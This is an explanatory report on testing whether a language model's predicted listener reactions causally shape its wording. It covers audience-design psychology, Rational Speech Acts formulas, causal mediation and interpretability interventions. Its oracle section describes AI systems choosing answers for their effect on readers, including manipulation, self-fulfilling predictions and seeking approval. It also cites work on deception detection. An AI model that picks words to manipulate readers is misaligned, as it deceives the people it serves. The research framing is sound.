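# Testing whether predicted listener reactions causally shape a language model's outputs

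## The question, its origins and the terms it needs

A large language model produces text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of a word) should come next. Most people use these models as chat assistants, reading and reacting to what they write. Given a blunt remark and a short account of the person who hears it, a current model can usually predict whether that person would be hurt or amused. This ability does not show whether anything like that prediction influences the model's own choice of words. Research on that question draws on the psychology of language, AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network).

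Suppose a nervous baker asks a model how her cake tasted. The model has notes from a taster who found the cake dry and too sweet. It replies that the flavour has promise and that ten minutes less in the oven would help the crumb.

The reply may have been gentle because the model predicted that blunt words would hurt the baker and chose words that would not. Training may instead have given it a habit of writing softly to nervous people, which would not require predicting how she would feel. A third possibility is that her message was soft and hesitant and the model continued in the same tone.

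Each of these explanations leads to the same reply, so the reply alone can't distinguish them. They differ in what they imply about other conversations. Suppose the baker had mentioned that the last judge softened his criticism, and that the softening upset her more than the criticism did. A model that works from predicted reactions should then be more direct. A model that acts from habit will probably stay gentle, since she is still nervous, and a model that copies tone will match the tone of her message.

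In this report, the listener is whoever reads or hears the output, whether a customer, a character in a story or a program that simulates a user. A predicted reaction is an estimate of how the listener would respond to one candidate reply. The model might state this estimate in words, or the estimate might exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the network.

### Traits, wants and reactions

People often confuse predicted reactions with two other kinds of inference about a user, traits and wants. "She is anxious" describes a trait. Like her age or her skill with an oven, it doesn't depend on what the model writes next. "She would like some encouragement before Saturday" describes a want, which a model can serve in much the same way as it follows an instruction, by treating it as a request for a certain kind of text. "If the reply contains the word *dry*, she will withdraw from the competition"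 predicts a reaction to a particular wording, and the prediction would be different for a different wording.

Two users can share a trait but want different things, or share both and still react differently to the same reply. Of two equally nervous bakers, one may want comfort and the other the truth. Even if both want honest feedback, one may take "dense" as a useful note and the other as an insult. A network could represent the trait and the want accurately without ever predicting a reaction. A researcher who finds the user's anxiety represented inside a network has therefore found part of a user model (information about who the user is or what the user wants), but not yet a prediction of how the user would react to a reply.

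Theories of human conversation also distinguish between describing a listener and predicting how that listener will respond. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, propose that each party to a conversation keeps a "partner model" with three parameters: an identity, which sets what the partner is likely to mean and which linguistic forms suit them; a fidelity, which sets how reliably messages and words match up for them; and an estimate of how much they know. These parameters describe the partner. The speaker makes a prediction only when speaking, by looking for the utterance from which this partner will best recover the message and weighing that against the effort of producing it.

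### How human speakers tailor their words

Psychologists debated this question about people long before anyone raised it about machines. They use the term "audience design" for shaping an utterance to suit the person addressed. In a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, which Wu and Cai describe, people talking about postcards of New York used only place names when they believed they were talking to a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they did not.

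A speaker who adds a few words about the building for an out-of-towner may have imagined the listener's blank look. But the speaker could get the same result by sorting the listener into a category and talking the way one talks to people in that category. In *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production*, Ferreira (2019) uses the term "feedforward effects" for adjustments that rest on already known properties of the addressee, such as being a child or an adult, and attributes them to one-shot production.

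Showing that the listener benefited also does little to show that a predicted reaction shaped the reply. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* points out that perceivers routinely benefit from regularities that nobody designed for them, as when people predict the path of a bouncing ball. Gentle replies may well comfort bakers, but that doesn't establish how the replies came about.

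Researchers needed a case in which the speaker's own situation stayed fixed and only the listener's changed. Horton and Keysar (1996) built one in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, where common ground means the information that speaker and listener share. The University of Edinburgh's course page *Pragmatics > Common Ground* explains the design with triangles. A speaker has to describe a large triangle to a listener, and the speaker can also see a smaller one. In one condition the listener sees the small triangle too, so it makes sense to say "the big triangle". In the other, the small triangle is hidden from the listener, who doesn't need the word "big". The speaker sees the same two triangles in both conditions, so any difference in the descriptions must come from the speaker taking the listener's view into account.

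With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when both parties could see both triangles. Under time pressure, their descriptions no longer showed any sensitivity to what the addressee knew. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan an utterance from their own point of view rather than for the audience, then screen the plan for things the listener could not follow, and that hurried speakers skip the screening.

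This result has two lessons for language models. First, testing only the easy condition can mislead. A hurried speaker who says "the big triangle" when both triangles are in plain view looks considerate, and the lack of consideration shows only when one triangle is hidden from the addressee. Second, a prediction can act late, as a filter on a draft, and still be a real cause of the output. Because the experiment manipulated what the addressee could see, it shows that unhurried speakers use that information, but it does not separately show that they imagined the addressee puzzling over the word "big".

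Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argued that research on language use needed stricter rules of evidence before it could draw strong conclusions about common ground. Some later findings support him. According to the University of Edinburgh page, speakers in an experiment by Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) earned points or cash for keeping a hidden object secret, but the reward made them more likely to say "big" and give it away. The speakers had every reason to consider the listener's view, and presumably knew what the listener could see, yet they still failed to keep their own view out of what they said.

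The idea that the model merely copied the baker's tone has a counterpart in the same debate. Speakers tend to reuse sentence constructions they have just heard or produced. For example, they are more likely to produce a passive after another passive, such as "John was handed a book". Pickering and Garrod, whose work the Edinburgh page discusses, argue that two people in a conversation can come to talk alike through low-level processes of this kind, without separately working out what the other knows.

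Researchers have also studied the habit explanation in people. In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) imagine that a man with a foreign accent asks a woman named Ann for directions. She may reason that English is not his first language, so he will miss rare words and she should avoid them. Or the accent may make her think "tourist", and she may then use short sentences and clear speech out of habit. Her directions would sound the same either way. Because ordinary talk is so full of conventions, Blokpoel and colleagues used a two-player game without words, played on a three-by-three board. Only the sender sees where both players' tokens should end up, and she has five seconds to show the receiver where his belongs by moving her own.

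An earlier study with this kind of game found that senders paused longer on the receiver's target square when they believed the receiver was a child. The senders may have been thinking about the child's mind, but Blokpoel and colleagues point out that they could also have followed a rule of thumb, starting with longer pauses for children and shortening them if they proved unnecessary. They therefore examined how a sender changed her next signal after the receiver made a particular kind of mistake. In data from 46 participants, the changes were too specific to be explained by simple rules that map an error onto a correction, and perspective taking explained them more economically.

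That is decent evidence about people, but weaker evidence about language models. The argument works by ruling out *simple* rules, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers has room for many complicated ones. Its learned habits could be far more finely graded than "speak slowly to tourists".

### A formula for choosing words

Psychologists also have a mathematical version of the speaker who thinks ahead. The Rational Speech Acts model comes from work by Frank and Goodman in 2012, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out step by step. It begins with an imagined listener who takes words literally. On hearing an utterance *u*, this listener discards every state of the world in which *u* would be false and spreads belief evenly over the rest (assuming no prior reason to favour one state). The speaker,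 who knows the true state *s*, then picks words by this rule:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The speaker is more likely to use an utterance if it makes the imagined listener more likely to recover the right meaning, and less likely to use it if it has a high cost *C(u)*, which can reflect its length. The number α controls how strongly the speaker favors the best option.

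In the standard example, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and the speaker must pick out the blue circle with a single word. "Blue" fits two objects, so the literal listener would choose the right one with probability 0.5. "Circle" fits only one, so the probability is 1. "Green" and "square" are false of the target, so the speaker rules them out. If the remaining words take equal effort to say and α is 1, the speaker says "circle" with probability ⅔ and "blue" with probability ⅓. If α is 2, the formula squares the listener's probabilities, and the speaker's become ⅘ and ⅕.

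In this formula, the predicted reaction is an explicit term, the one for the listener. It takes a different value for each candidate utterance, and changing it alone would change the choice of words. Scontras and colleagues warn against concluding that a speaker whose choices fit the formula must be carrying out the calculation, and a person could indeed come to fit it through practice alone. They present the framework as a description of the problem that speakers solve, and deliberately make no claim about how speakers solve it.

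For the baker, recovery of the meaning is only part of the story, since her feelings count as well. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the formula to cover them. Their speaker weighs three kinds of usefulness:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}}U_{\text{pres}} - C$$

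The first term is informativeness, as before. The second is kindness, measured by how favorable a message the listener will take from the words, whether or not it is true. The third is self-presentation, measured by how likely the listener is to conclude that the speaker cares about honesty and kindness in some chosen proportion. The weights ω set how much each term counts.

Yoon and colleagues tested the formula on 202 people, who read scenarios such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Participants learned Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They then chose what she would say from "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. When the poem was bad and Ann wanted both, people tended to choose phrases like "It wasn't terrible". The three-part formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the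 choices. A version without the kindness term accounted for 96%, so raw fit barely distinguishes the two, but the full version did at least 50,000 times better than the next best in a comparison that penalises extra flexibility.

The experimenters, though, had told participants what Ann was trying to do. The participants' choices match what a forecast of Bob's feelings would produce, but the result doesn't show whether they made that forecast each time or knew from experience what people say about a bad poem. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since fitted the same kind of formula to language models' choices in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. In one of their vignettes, a baker asks, "How did my cake taste?"

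### Answers chosen for their effect

The question also arose separately in AI safety. Some researchers have proposed that a very capable AI would be safer as an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain that this restriction is not enough, because people read the answers and act on them. If the system is rewarded for an outcome that its answers can bring about, the answer that earns the most reward is the one that leads readers to produce that outcome, whether or not it is the most accurate.

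In one numerical example, an oracle predicts the profits of 26 invented companies, and investors read the predictions. Once a prediction is public, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company makes 7.8 and the prediction is wrong. To be accurate after publication, the oracle should predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction comes true because investors believe it.

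Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns reward only on those occasions, so its best policy is to state the expected value of the quantity given that nobody reads the answer, which for this company is 6. In a small trial with a simple neural network, the error on unread answers fell to zero. The error on published answers remained, as it should, because the network was predicting what would happen if nobody read its answers.

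Such a system has even more freedom when it answers in words than when it answers in numbers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing an answer may pick the phrasing that makes the answer come true. When the question is about future dangers, people would rather have a warning that proves false because they act on it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls the general problem performativity.

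Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and pursues reward without scruple. Their argument doesn't show that today's chat assistants work this way, but it does give a reason to care about the mechanism behind a reply. Most people would welcome a model that softens a verdict because it predicts the reader will be hurt. But a system that picks words by their predicted effect on a reader could also pick them to win approval or close a sale, and a system that only reports, or only follows habits of style, could not do so as flexibly.

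### Looking inside the network

Experiments on prompts and replies treat the model as a closed box. Other experiments open it, and they need some vocabulary.

A language model is a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for every token of the text, transforms it, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. Any information the model has computed about the baker by a given layer must be somewhere in that layer's activations.

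A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a variable from a model's activations. To build one for nervousness, a researcher runs the model on many messages from nervous and calm users, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new messages, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

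Steering means changing a model's activations. For example, a researcher can find a direction in activation space that separates nervous users from calm ones, add a vector along that direction as the model writes its reply, and check whether the reply becomes gentler. If it does, that direction can influence the tone.

In ablation, the researcher deletes a component of the network, or removes from the activations whatever lies along a chosen direction, and has the model answer the baker again. If the reply loses its gentleness but is otherwise intact, the gentleness depended on what was removed. But if the whole reply becomes incoherent, the ablation may only have damaged the model.

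## What it means for a predicted reaction to cause a choice of words

The nervous baker's message can influence the model's reply in more than one way. In one, the model forms a user model from the message and uses it to estimate how she would react to a candidate reply such as "It was dry" and to a softer one. The two estimates then affect which reply it writes.

Other routes skip the estimates. Copying her tone or carrying out a request runs straight from the message to the reply, and a learned habit runs straight from the user model to the reply. A causal graph shows these routes as arrows from each variable to whatever it influences:

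- prompt → user model → predicted reactions → reply
- prompt → reply
- user model → reply

Candidate replies also feed into the predicted reactions. The baker's real reaction is not in the graph because it comes after the reply and can't influence it. The predicted reactions are a mediator, a variable that lies between a cause and its outcome. The model uses its predictions if there is an arrow from the predicted reactions to the reply, and the strength of that arrow is how much they affect the reply.

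### Two invented models

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real system. A model chooses between a blunt reply and a gentle one. It predicts the listener's reaction to each on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and chooses by this rule:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blunt})}{P(\text{gentle})} = b + \lambda\,(R_{\text{blunt}} - R_{\text{gentle}})$$

The left side is the log-odds of a blunt reply, which is zero when both replies are equally likely. On the right, *b* is the model's lean towards bluntness when it expects the same reaction to both replies, and λ is the weight it gives to the predictions. Suppose *b* is 0.5, λ is 2, and the model predicts 0.2 for the blunt reply to the nervous baker and 0.8 for the gentle one. The log-odds are then 0.5 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.7, which is a 33% chance of bluntness. Swapping the two predictions raises the log-odds to 1.7 and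 the chance to 85%. If λ is 0, the model may still compute the predictions, but the chance is 62% whatever they are.

Suppose another model follows a fixed rule. It starts from the same log-odds of 0.5 and subtracts 1.2 if the listener is sensitive. For the nervous baker, its log-odds are also −0.7, so it too is blunt 33% of the time. The table gives each model's chance of a blunt reply in five situations.

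| Listener | Predicted reaction to blunt / gentle | Forecasting model | Rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.2 / 0.8 | 33% | 33% |
| Not sensitive | 0.5 / 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Sensitive | 0.8 / 0.2 | 85% | 33% |
| Sensitive | 0.5 / 0.5 | 62% | 33% |
| Not sensitive | 0.2 / 0.8 | 33% | 62% |

Comparing a nervous baker with a thick-skinned one can't distinguish the models, because it covers only the top two rows, where they behave identically. Asking the models how the baker would react doesn't help, and neither does finding the prediction with a probe, because the rule model may make the prediction without using it to choose its words. Checking whether each model tends to write the reply it predicts the baker will take better doesn't help either, because both do so with the nervous baker.

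The models differ only in the last three rows, where the type of listener and the predicted reactions no longer go together. Exchanging the reactions also lets the experimenter measure λ. The forecasting model's log-odds rise by 2.4, from −0.7 to 1.7, while the difference between the reactions changes by 1.2, so λ is 2.4 / 1.2 = 2. For the rule model, λ is 0. Measuring λ takes many replies, because the forecasting model would still write a gentle reply 15% of the time after the exchange.

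All this assumes that the exchange changes only the predicted reactions. A prompt about a nervous baker who prefers blunt feedback could easily act as an instruction to be blunt, and a model that follows instructions without using predicted reactions would then change its reply too. Experiments that change predicted reactions have to account for that possibility.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

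A real model could rely on both the habit and the forecast. Suppose a third invented model subtracts 0.6 for a sensitive listener and gives the predictions a weight of 1. With the nervous baker, it is blunt 33% of the time, like the other two. With a calm baker who would take either reply equally well, it is blunt 62% of the time. The question is how much of that difference comes from the predictions.

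Statisticians have definitions for this. Let *x* be the prompt from the nervous baker, *x\** the prompt from the calm one, and *Y* the chance of a blunt reply. *R(x)* stands for the reactions the model predicts when it reads *x*. *Y(x, R(x\*))* is then the chance of bluntness if the prompt comes from the nervous baker but the predictions are those for the calm one. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the following quantities, which researchers average over many cases:

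$$\text{Total effect} = Y(x) - Y(x^*)$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = Y(x, R(x^*)) - Y(x^*)$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = Y(x^*, R(x)) - Y(x^*)$$

For the mixed model, the total effect is a 29.06-percentage-point fall in the chance of bluntness. Changing the prompt while keeping the calm baker's predictions lowers that chance from 62.25% to 47.50%, a direct effect of 14.74 points. Changing only the predictions while keeping the calm prompt also lowers it by 14.74 points.

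Those two numbers add up to slightly more than the total. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models, but converting log-odds into probabilities is not linear. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) and *MediPFN* (2026) give a version that always adds up, which measures the indirect effect with the nervous baker's prompt already in place, as *Y(x) − Y(x, R(x\*))*. For the mixed model, this indirect effect is 14.32 points, which added to the direct effect of 14.74 gives the total of 29.06.

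The choice of version makes hardly any difference here, but it can make a large one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, neither works without the other, so both natural effects are zero by Pearl's definitions, even though treatment cures the patient. A language model could behave similarly if it used its predictions only when the user sounded upset. Inserting a prediction of hurt into a calm conversation would then change nothing, although the same prediction strongly affected its choice of words in the upset one.

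### Why the prediction has to move separately

The direct effect has a simpler variant, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. The researcher holds the mediator, here the predicted reactions, at one value and changes the prompt. Any change in the reply then comes by another route. The indirect effect has no such variant, because no variable can be held fixed to block an arrow that runs straight from prompt to reply.

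The researcher needs *Y(x\*, R(x))*, the model's output when the calm baker's prompt is combined with the nervous baker's predicted reactions. Changing the prompt from calm to nervous doesn't produce this combination, because the predicted reactions change too. This obstacle is fundamental in medicine, where Robins and colleagues point out that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator corresponds to such a quantity, because one patient would have to receive two levels of the same treatment at once.

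In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations, and copies them over the corresponding activations during a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method step by step. Patching would produce the required combination, provided the researcher knew which activations held the predicted reactions. If the copied activations also carried the information that the user is nervous, they could soften the reply through a habit of answering nervous users gently, rather than through the predicted reaction.

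Without an intervention, a correlation between predicted reactions and word choice would not show that the predictions cause the choice. Suppose a researcher found, across thousands of conversations, that the model writes more gently when it predicts a bad reaction to bluntness. A listener's nervousness makes the model predict a worse reaction to bluntness, and it may also soften the reply through habit, so the correlation could appear even if λ were 0.

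Recording the user model doesn't fully solve this. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that when an earlier mediator affects both a later mediator and the outcome, data alone do not determine the natural effects through the later one, even if researchers can observe and control for the earlier one. They need further assumptions about the form of the relationships. They also need overlap, which *MediPFN* lists among its conditions, so the data must include nervous bakers who would welcome bluntness and calm ones it would hurt.

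Robins and colleagues suggest treating the cause as a bundle of components that an experimenter can set separately. A prompt seems well suited to this, since one sentence can describe the baker and another can describe how she responds to criticism. It is harder to find a component that affects the outcome only through the mediator. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, whose obvious components are the quality of the artificial knee and of the surgeon. If the mediator is walking speed, both components probably affect it, and it is hard to imagine a realistic way to separate its contribution. Likewise, telling the model that soft criticism upset the baker changes the predicted reaction, but it may also change the user model, perhaps by making her seem more confident.

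*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) holds that a natural indirect effect has empirical meaning only if one can, at least in principle, think of interventions that would produce it. This requirement is useful for language models too. Anyone who claims that predicted hurt softened the reply should explain how one could change the predicted hurt without changing anything else about the baker.

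### Sufficiency and necessity

The two versions of the indirect effect correspond to different experiments. In one, the researcher inserts the prediction of hurt into the calm baker's conversation. If the reply softens, the prediction was sufficient to soften it there. In the other, the researcher removes the prediction of hurt from the nervous baker's conversation. If the reply is no longer gentle, the prediction was necessary for its gentleness. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses both measurements, with the same interpretation, for components inside a network.

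Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both A and B, removing A switches C off, but restoring A alone does nothing while B is off. If either one is enough, restoring A switches C on, but removing A does nothing while B is on. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends combining removal with insertion.

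"Necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings here than in logic. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses them to describe what happens under particular interventions, in one trained model, on the inputs tested. It also requires effects to be specific, meaning that comparable random interventions do not produce them. If any vector of the same size made the reply blunter, the result would not be evidence that predicted hurt affects bluntness. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that the signal must be informative before the decisive text appears. A model might predict the listener's reaction only after settling on its words, and a probe at that point would detect a prediction that resulted from the choice.

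Inserting a signal can also make a model use information it normally ignores. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a model represented what a sender wanted but did not act on it until researchers added the corresponding direction to its activations. This result shows only that the added signal was sufficient to change the output. To show that the model ordinarily relies on a prediction, researchers need to remove or alter the prediction it forms by itself.

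### Aiming at a reaction

A predicted reaction can influence a model's reply even if the model doesn't choose the reply to bring about a reaction. For example, a model might add a stock apology whenever it predicts distress, even for listeners who find apologies annoying. The prediction causes the apology, but the model isn't selecting the words that would leave the listener happiest. The claim that a model aims to make the listener happy is therefore stronger than the claim that its predictions affect its replies.

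*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for this kind of claim. An agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

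In the baker's case, the guarantee is that she will be just as content after a blunt reply as after a gentle one, which sets both predicted reactions to 0.8 in the invented example. The forecasting model's chance of bluntness then rises from 33% to 62%, because only the predicted difference between her reactions had kept it lower, while the rule model's chance stays at 33%.

The formal version compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π̂. Let *U* be what the agent values and *Z* the outcomes in question:

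$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Z \text{ fixed as under } \pi\big]$$

An agent intended a set of outcomes *Z* if an alternative action would have been at least as good with *Z* guaranteed, and if no smaller set meets this condition. Ward and colleagues use sets because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would not give for only one of these benefits. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but this doesn't count as intended because the smallest set leaves it out. Ward and colleagues also apply the test to each situation separately, so that outcomes that would have come about by chance don't count as intended.

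We cannot directly observe what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the behaviour changes when the outcome is held fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every intervention and departs from a policy only when another is strictly better. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and showing that a system meets it requires no claim about the system's inner life.

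The behavioural version also ascribes intention rather readily. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so for any system that adapts to interventions. For example, guaranteeing the baker's contentment removes both the predicted distress and the stock apology, so a reflex passes the test. Telling the model that apologies make her feel worse would be more revealing. A model that aims at her contentment should then leave out the apology, while a reflex triggered by predicted distress would still produce it.

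Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw the same distinction with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests a conditioned habit. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, has a belief about how the opponent will respond and would play differently if that belief were different.

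Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. After the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. In another conversation, the experimenters instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple" instead. Each result is a single demonstration, and the second shows intention only towards a goal that the experimenters supplied.

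Another of their cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Alternatively, naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. A promise that the baker will be fine could have a similar side effect, such as making her seem less nervous.

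### A prediction that changes only the tone

Suppose the model tells both a nervous baker and a calm one that their cake was dry and too sweet. Because it predicts that the nervous baker will be hurt, it adds a friendly opening line for her. The prediction affects the wording but not the verdict.

On the usual definition of a cause, a predicted reaction that changes an answer's warmth but not its verdict still counts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that the philosopher David Lewis extended his theory of causation to include influence on how or when an event occurs, not just whether it occurs. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) observes that causal questions about language models usually concern properties of the text, such as its topic or style, rather than individual tokens. The result depends on which property the researcher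 measures, so a researcher here would correctly find an effect on warmth and none on the verdict.

Counting any difference in the text as an effect would be too lenient, because even a trivial change to a prompt can alter a word. Researchers therefore need to choose which property of the text to compare before they see the results. The choice also affects how much the finding matters, because a prediction that adds a friendly line is less worrying than one that determines whether the model tells the baker about the dry crumb.

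### Two predictions where one would be enough

Now suppose the baker's sister will read the reply too. The model predicts that blunt words would hurt both women, and either prediction alone would make it write gently. If a researcher removes just one prediction, the reply stays gentle because of the other, but removing both makes it blunt. Under the simplest definition of use, the model uses a prediction only if changing that prediction alone would change the output. By that definition, the model uses neither prediction, even though together they make the reply gentle.

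Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller explains it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either one hadn't thrown, so removing one throw at a time fails to identify either as a cause. His remedy is to insert causes as well as remove them. If a conversation contains no prediction of hurt, adding either the one about the sister or the one about the baker would make the reply gentler. A researcher could also remove both predictions together. For the same reason, the guarantee test has to cover both women, and the version for sets of outcomes allows this.

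It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. But researchers had found backup components, which take over only when the main component fails. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, certain components copy a person's name to complete a sentence, and backup components can do the same if those fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each group in turn, the main group scored only 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When they used a measure that also held possible substitutes at their original values, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

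A learned habit can act as a backup for a prediction. For example, a model might write gently if the listener is sensitive *or* if it predicts that bluntness would hurt. With the nervous baker, exchanging the predicted reactions would leave this model's chance of bluntness at 33%, just as for the rule model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use predictions. The calm baker gives a better test because the habit doesn't apply to her. If the model becomes gentler when it predicts that blunt words would hurt her, the prediction is affecting its choice of words.

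## Comparing a model's predictions with its choices

The simplest test of the nervous baker's case doesn't require access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the model in one conversation how she would react to "It was dry", has it write the reply in another, and checks whether the reply is consistent with the prediction. If the model predicts that bluntness will crush her but writes a blunt reply, the prediction seems to have had little effect on the reply. Most experiments of this kind concern characters in stories, patients, or opponents in games rather than people reading the model's output. They still show how often a model's choices don't match its predictions, and how hard it is to interpret the cases where they do.

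### Knowing what someone thinks without applying it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models that can infer what someone knows also apply that inference. In one two-sentence story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model answers three questions. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Mary can't see through the can, so anyone who answers the first question correctly should have no trouble with the other two.

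Across 1,147 stories, GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0% on awareness, 40.6% on behaviour and 22.3% on judgment, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models, including GPT-5, scored above 95% on awareness but still did at least 30% worse on behaviour. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 80% on behaviour. GPT-4o-mini's judgment score is too low to come from guessing, so its errors must have been systematic. It probably judged Mary by what the story reveals about the chips and ignored what she could know.

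In the causal graph for the baker, these questions test the arrow from the user model to the predicted reaction, which comes one step before the reply. A model can correctly infer that Mary is unaware of the mould and still predict that she will report it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the shortfall as a difference between two accuracies:

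$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{accuracy on explicit questions} - \text{accuracy on applied questions}$$

Explicit questions ask what someone believes or feels, and applied questions ask what follows from it. On the SimpleToM stories, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly but only 27.5% of the applied ones, a gap of 71.9 points. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing and doesn't show this gap. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because a model could be doing equally well or equally badly on both kinds of question.

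The gap could arise because the model lacks the skill to reason from a belief to behaviour, or because it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it unprompted. To test this, Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt, and Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training a few of its weights on a related question and its answer raised accuracy to only 37.1%, while combining the two methods raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected, although Saxena and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

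When the prompt contained a worked example, Llama's accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Llama may have picked up a pattern of answers that happened to suit one type of question, rather than improving at social reasoning. The gap also depends on the benchmark. On OpenToM, another set of stories, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points across three models. On DynToM, which follows mental states over time, one model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions.

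The reminder result is a good reason to collect a model's prediction and its reply in separate conversations. A model that has just written down how the baker feels may use that sentence in its reply, even if it would never have used the same information without writing it down first.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion instead of invented stories. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and picks out a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the other, it sees a description of those six states without the conversation and picks the continuation that fits them. The second task comes close to predicting a listener's reaction, since the model has to work out what a person in a given state of mind will say next.

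Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on the first task and near or below the 25% chance level on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring about 83% on the second task. When weaker models read its reasoning, their scores rose by up to 76 points, though the reasoning may just have revealed the right option.

The forecasting task is artificial by design. Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation because models that see it can pick the continuation that stays on topic, and accuracy rose steadily as they restored it. Human checkers disagreed more often about these items, and 54.3% of them passed the checks, compared with 83.25% of the items about mental states. A professional counsellor nevertheless scored 100% on a sample of 20. Low scores here show that models struggle to forecast from a psychological profile alone. They may do better with the baker, whose message they are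 given.

Most of the models in these studies are small or date from before 2026, so the gap may be narrower in current systems. The two exceptions, o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, both reason before they answer, but so does GPT-5, which matched neither.

### Judging a reply and writing one
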